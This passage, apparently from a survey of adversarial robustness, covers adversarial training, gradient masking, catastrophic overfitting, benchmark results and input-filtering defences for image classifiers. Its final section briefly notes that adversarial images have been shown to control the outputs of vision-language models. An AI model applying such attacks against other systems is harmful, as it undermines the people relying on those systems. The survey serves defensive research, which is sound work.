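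As adversarial training of ResNet-50 networks became stronger, the mean squared slope fell by a factor of about 1,700, which means the slope's length fell by a factor of 41. The distance over which the linear prediction held stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 levels. The strongest training allowed changes with a Euclidean length of 5, or about 3.3 levels per value, so the features stopped following the prediction after a fifteenth of that distance. At 37 levels, the squared movement of the features was 658 times the linear prediction.

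These results are compatible with a large drop in curvature, because Szymkowiak and colleagues measure the error as a share of the predicted change. If the slope and the error of the linear approximation both shrink to a fortieth, the relative error stays the same, but the absolute error, which γ measures, is forty times smaller. The absolute error matters more for robustness because an attacker has to change the output by a certain amount to reach the boundary. The experiment also used features and random directions instead of the loss and attack directions, so comparing the numbers directly would mean little.

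Szymkowiak and colleagues tested attack directions in ordinary networks. If four ImageNet classifiers had been exactly linear, DeepFool's first step would have changed the label of every image. It changed 8.5% to 39.4% of them, depending on the network. In a typical image, though, the step moved the difference between the two scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. They also tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images that, like FGSM, takes a step along the sign of a gradient. ODIN's score changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. The gradient of an ordinary network is therefore a good guide to which direction to move an image, but not to how far. The linear explanation of why attacks succeed requires only a good direction, and the error in distance is why several small steps work better than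 one large one.

### Which directions gain margin

Adversarial training widens the margin more in some directions than in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the margin separately for changes of different spatial frequency, from low-frequency changes that vary smoothly across an image to high-frequency ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. For each frequency band, they restricted DeepFool to changes within the band and recorded the shortest one that altered the label.

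Ordinary networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even. To find out whether this came from the data or the design of the networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, so they depend on which frequencies contain useful patterns.

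Adversarial training increased the margin most in high-frequency directions on all three datasets. This is odd because the attack's perturbations during training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency.

An artificial dataset of 100-dimensional points shows how this can happen. Along one direction, the two classes lie at +s and −s. Along a second, they alternate every 10 units, like stripes. The remaining directions contain only noise. When s was below 0.2, a network separated the classes by the stripes and made almost no use of the first direction. Once s exceeded 0.5, it abruptly switched to separating them along the first direction with a single flat boundary. Its test accuracy was always 100%. Shifting the examples by a few tenths of a unit along the first direction had changed the boundary along the second, where no example had moved.

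Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to some of the patterns it had used, because the attack spoils those patterns by moving the images slightly. CIFAR-10 networks used high-frequency patterns before adversarial training and largely ignored them afterwards. This explanation fits the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that spoiling one pattern can change how the network uses others.

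The effect can also be very local. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions and continued training. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. Adversarial training seems to push the boundary back around each example more than it corrects a fault they all share.

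### Gradient masking

A network can withstand an attack that uses its gradients even though adversarial examples still exist close to its inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. The row with zero slope in the table of margins is the simplest case. More often the gradient is nonzero but changes so quickly that the attack moves in the wrong direction.

Weak adversarial training can produce this condition. Qin and colleagues trained wide CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps, always with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested them with a much stronger attack.

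| PGD steps in training (Qin and colleagues) | Error of the linear approximation, γ | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A loss of 10 is very high, because it means the correct class has a probability of only about 0.00005. Plots of the loss around a test image were jagged after training with one step and smooth after training with eight steps.

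Single-step training can go wrong because it measures the loss at only one altered version of each image, chosen using the gradient. That loss can fall because the network has become robust throughout the permitted range, or because the gradient now leads to a harmless change while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the range. The second outcome is impossible if the loss surface is straight, because the gradient then always gives the worst change. Penalising γ prevents this outcome by keeping the surface close to straight. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, two-step training with a penalty on γ alone gave 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training.

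### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training often works at first and then fails suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

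Gradient alignment measures how close the loss is to linear around an image. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the permitted range, and it equals 1 if the loss is linear. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, which means that the gradient at the image no longer predicted the gradient nearby.

The collapse can also happen in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so slight changes to the image switched many of its ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

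A popular remedy, due to Wong and colleagues, starts the FGSM step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had thought that it helped by making the training examples more varied. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, practically the same as the 45.6% for random starts, while full steps of 8/255 reached 36.4%. Random starts raised the largest perturbation limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again.

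GradAlign penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 even at a perturbation size of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the linear approximation, much as Qin and colleagues do. However, Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not required.

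Remedies that need less compute now come close to the same goal. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adjusts the norm that shapes the single step, using 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training, and reports no collapse at a perturbation size of 8/255. Collapse remains a problem, and *SORA* (2026) still describes it as a sudden loss of all robustness to PGD within a few passes through the data.

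Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse at a much finer scale by saving the weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero.

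Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. On a straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% relative to its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. This prevented lasting collapse in every run of a training method that had otherwise collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. It failed with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted as well.

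The collapse is easy to miss if the evaluation uses a weak attack. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, even though ten steps could easily defeat the network.

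## What adversarial training does not repair

Adversarial training protects a network against changes of one chosen kind and size to images like those in the training set. This protection is incomplete, and the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The protection weakens or disappears against other kinds of changes, larger changes, or changes to images unlike those in the training set.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

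A network can look robust under a weak attack and fail completely under a stronger one, so most researchers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change to the image that alters its label, and one uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by this accuracy, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the leader in each category. It also includes a larger ImageNet network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which scored higher than any of Bunzel's entries.

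| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | RobustBench leader | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
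| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate in 2017, under a weaker attack, so robustness has improved, but slowly. The newest network in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. More recently, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a vision transformer on 50 million synthetic images and pushed its inner features toward those of the image generator. It was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 leader on unaltered images (95.1%) but less accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 (72.0%).

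### Scaling limits and invalid images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. The team trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to choose settings for a network that reached a record 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and to predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computation went into training. By these estimates, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

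Later results on CIFAR-10 fit this forecast. The current best network has the same architecture as the earlier record network and is only 1.6 percentage points more accurate under attack. Scaling has helped more on ImageNet, where Wang, Li and colleagues used about twelve times the computation of the previous best network, gained 11.4 points and saw no sign of levelling off. The ImageNet networks started from a lower accuracy, though, so they may be at an earlier point on a similar curve.

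Part of the predicted limit comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly. Even if they labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 of the images as invalid because too few labellers could identify the original object. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues had shown on MNIST, at much larger distances, that a permitted change can alter what an image shows. This evidently also happens at 8/255 when the attacked network is robust. But removing the invalid images raises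 the record network's accuracy only to 79.5%, because nearly three-quarters of its errors were on images that people could still label.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The best ordinary networks often have different designs from the robust ones, so Bunzel also compared networks with the same architecture. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean category, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 in the max-norm category, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The true gaps may be larger, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the max-norm categories had extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines use older training recipes.

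Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a network that ignores those patterns must be less accurate, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues argued for such a trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

Others attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of learning a robust boundary from limited data. Such a boundary is more complicated than an ordinary one, and therefore more likely to be wrong on new images. If so, more data should improve accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on about 13 million images instead of 1.3 million. Its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% on unaltered images and from 54.7% to 56.1% under a 20-step PGD attack.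 Part of the loss is therefore avoidable, but this doesn't show that all of it is, because an ordinary network would also benefit from more data.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested which training examples cause the problem. Some earlier methods gave more weight to correctly classified examples close to the boundary, on the theory that they determine where the boundary goes, while others weakened the attack on them. Wang, Ye and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and defined a boundary example as one that an attack of at most 0.8/255 could push across the boundary. They then weakened or removed the perturbations for one group of examples at a time.

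Weakening the perturbations on boundary examples hardly changed the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Weakening them on the other examples made the network much less robust. Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full-strength perturbations near the boundary act mostly as noise and needlessly complicate the boundary. They attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between distances in the input and distances among the network's internal features.

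The experiment supports the practical advice better than it supports this explanation. If a change of less than one brightness level can push an example across the boundary, the example is unlikely to withstand a change of eight levels, so it may have had little robustness to lose. Boundary examples are probably also a minority in a robust network, and if so, weakening the attack on them removes less of the training signal.

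### Changes of another size or shape

The training objective does not protect a network beyond the trained distance. Huang and colleagues list a large CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255, with an accuracy of 93.3% on unaltered images, 89.7% at 2/255 and 70.7% at 8/255. Accuracy fell by about 1.8 points per brightness level up to 2/255 and by 3.2 points per level from there to 8/255. Even if the rate rose no further beyond 8/255, accuracy would fall to about 45% at 16/255.

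The same network was 69.8% accurate under Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, compared with 87.3% for the leader in that category. The max-norm limit used in its training lets every value change by up to 0.031. A Euclidean change of 0.5 stays within that limit only if it is spread over at least 254 of the image's 3,072 values. An attacker who concentrates it on fewer values can make changes that the network was not trained on.

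On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues compared networks trained only against max-norm changes. In the last column of the table, the changes to an image can total at most 75, which is enough to turn 75 of its 150,528 values from black to white.

| Network (Wang, Li and colleagues) | Max norm 4/255 | Euclidean 2 | Sum of changes 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
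| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, trained on a billion images | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Every network did worst against concentrated changes. The largest network lost almost nothing in the Euclidean norm, so scale seems to help protection carry over to other kinds of change. However, the distances in the three columns are set by convention and don't make the attacks equally severe, so a small drop between columns doesn't prove that the protection is general.

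### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

Adversarial training uses only points close to training images, so it doesn't constrain a network's outputs on noise or unfamiliar images. An adversarially trained ReLU network is still a ReLU network, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the data still applies. Even within the pixel range, Salvatore and colleagues turned noise into images that robust networks classified with over 90% confidence.

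Unrecognisable images are a somewhat unfair test, since no training label covers them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore used pictures that people can classify. They tested four robust ImageNet networks in pairs, assigning each network in a pair a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network gave its assigned class a high probability. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

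Sixty people chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, and the majority choice predicted another person's answer about 86% of the time. The four networks matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The average therefore doesn't show that the networks did badly. The comparison is still informative because no network did much better than the others, and each was wrong on many pictures where people agreed.

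A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They matched an individual person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently doesn't give a network the same category boundaries as people, at least on pictures chosen to be contentious.

### Training for low confidence near the limit

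Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed a different training target in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). Standard adversarial training demands the correct label everywhere within the permitted distance. Their method instead asks the network to become less certain as the change grows. For K classes, the target probabilities are

λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × 1/K

where λ falls from 1 at the original image to 0 at the limit. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. At the limit, every class has a target of 0.1. After training, the network declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold.

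If a network is trained to stay confident up to the largest perturbation used in training, nothing in that training makes it less confident just beyond that limit. The method instead trains confidence to fall to its minimum by the limit. Confidence may then stay low for larger perturbations and for perturbations of other shapes, so the network can reject those inputs. ACET, by Hein and colleagues, similarly trains for low confidence around noise images.

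In a ReLU network, confidence must still rise again far from the data. The method protects by having the network refuse to answer, so an attacker who only wants to stop the network from working can still succeed. A fair test must search for confident errors, since an attack that only changes the label may stop at an image the network would have rejected.

### Adding noise and filtering the image

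Another approach changes the image before the network receives it. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (*A combination of noise and bilateral filters...*, 2026) add Gaussian noise and then apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter smooths each pixel using neighbours of similar colour, so it removes noise but keeps edges. According to their theory, the noise moves an attacked image out of thin regions where the network makes errors, and the filter moves it back toward natural images, so each handles errors that the other misses.

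They added this step to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, both in training and in use. Random noise can weaken gradient-based attacks, so the last column gives the result for a version of AutoAttack that averages over many random draws.

| Wide ResNet (Stalder and colleagues) | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, adversarial training only | 90.1% | 64.4% | not applicable |
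| Smaller, with noise and filter | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| Larger, adversarial training only | 93.0% | 71.4% | not applicable |
| Larger, with noise and filter | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The smaller network's gain of 6.5 points is probably overstated. Huang and colleagues list 67.3% for the same architecture with the same amount of synthetic data and the same training length, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully reproduce published baselines. Measured against Huang and colleagues' figure, the gain is 3.6 points. The larger network gains 1.6 points and loses almost three points on unaltered images, although the filtered version had only a third as much synthetic data.

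Averaging over the noise matters even more without adversarial training. A small network with noise and filtering was 36.5% accurate under a standard max-norm attack but only 18.9% under one that accounted for the randomness. RobustBench generally excludes defences with random steps because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, one built to defeat this particular defence. It works on filtered images without the added noise and bypasses gradient masking by the filter. Under this attack, the defence still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual distance, but its unusually large advantage at greater distances did not appear. Stalder and colleagues think gradient masking had produced that advantage. They designed both the defence and the attack, so an attack by another team would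 be more convincing.

### Current vision-language models

All these robustness figures describe image classifiers. Vision-language models take an image and text together, and many answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Their errors depend on the question as well as the image, and a classifier's margin is a poor guide to how easily a small change to the image would alter their answers.

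The evidence cited here on such models is indirect. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2,629 difficult images, but those images were made to attack a different network. The result therefore measures how well GPT-4 reads damaged images, not how well it withstands an attack designed for it. Bailey and colleagues reported in *Image Hijacks* (2023) that adversarial images could control the output of generative models, but the models they attacked are now several generations old.

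*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models, some of them trained contrastively, the method that produced CLIP. Random perturbations succeeded against them between 1.9% and 21.4% of the time. Five models trained on about 22 billion examples had rates of 3.6% to 10.4%, no better than the 1.9% to 4.9% for four models trained on 142 million. More data alone evidently does not guarantee resistance even to random changes. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle changes chosen to fool them, which can succeed at a much smaller size. None of these results gives the margin of a current vision-language model, and measuring it would require attacking the model itself.
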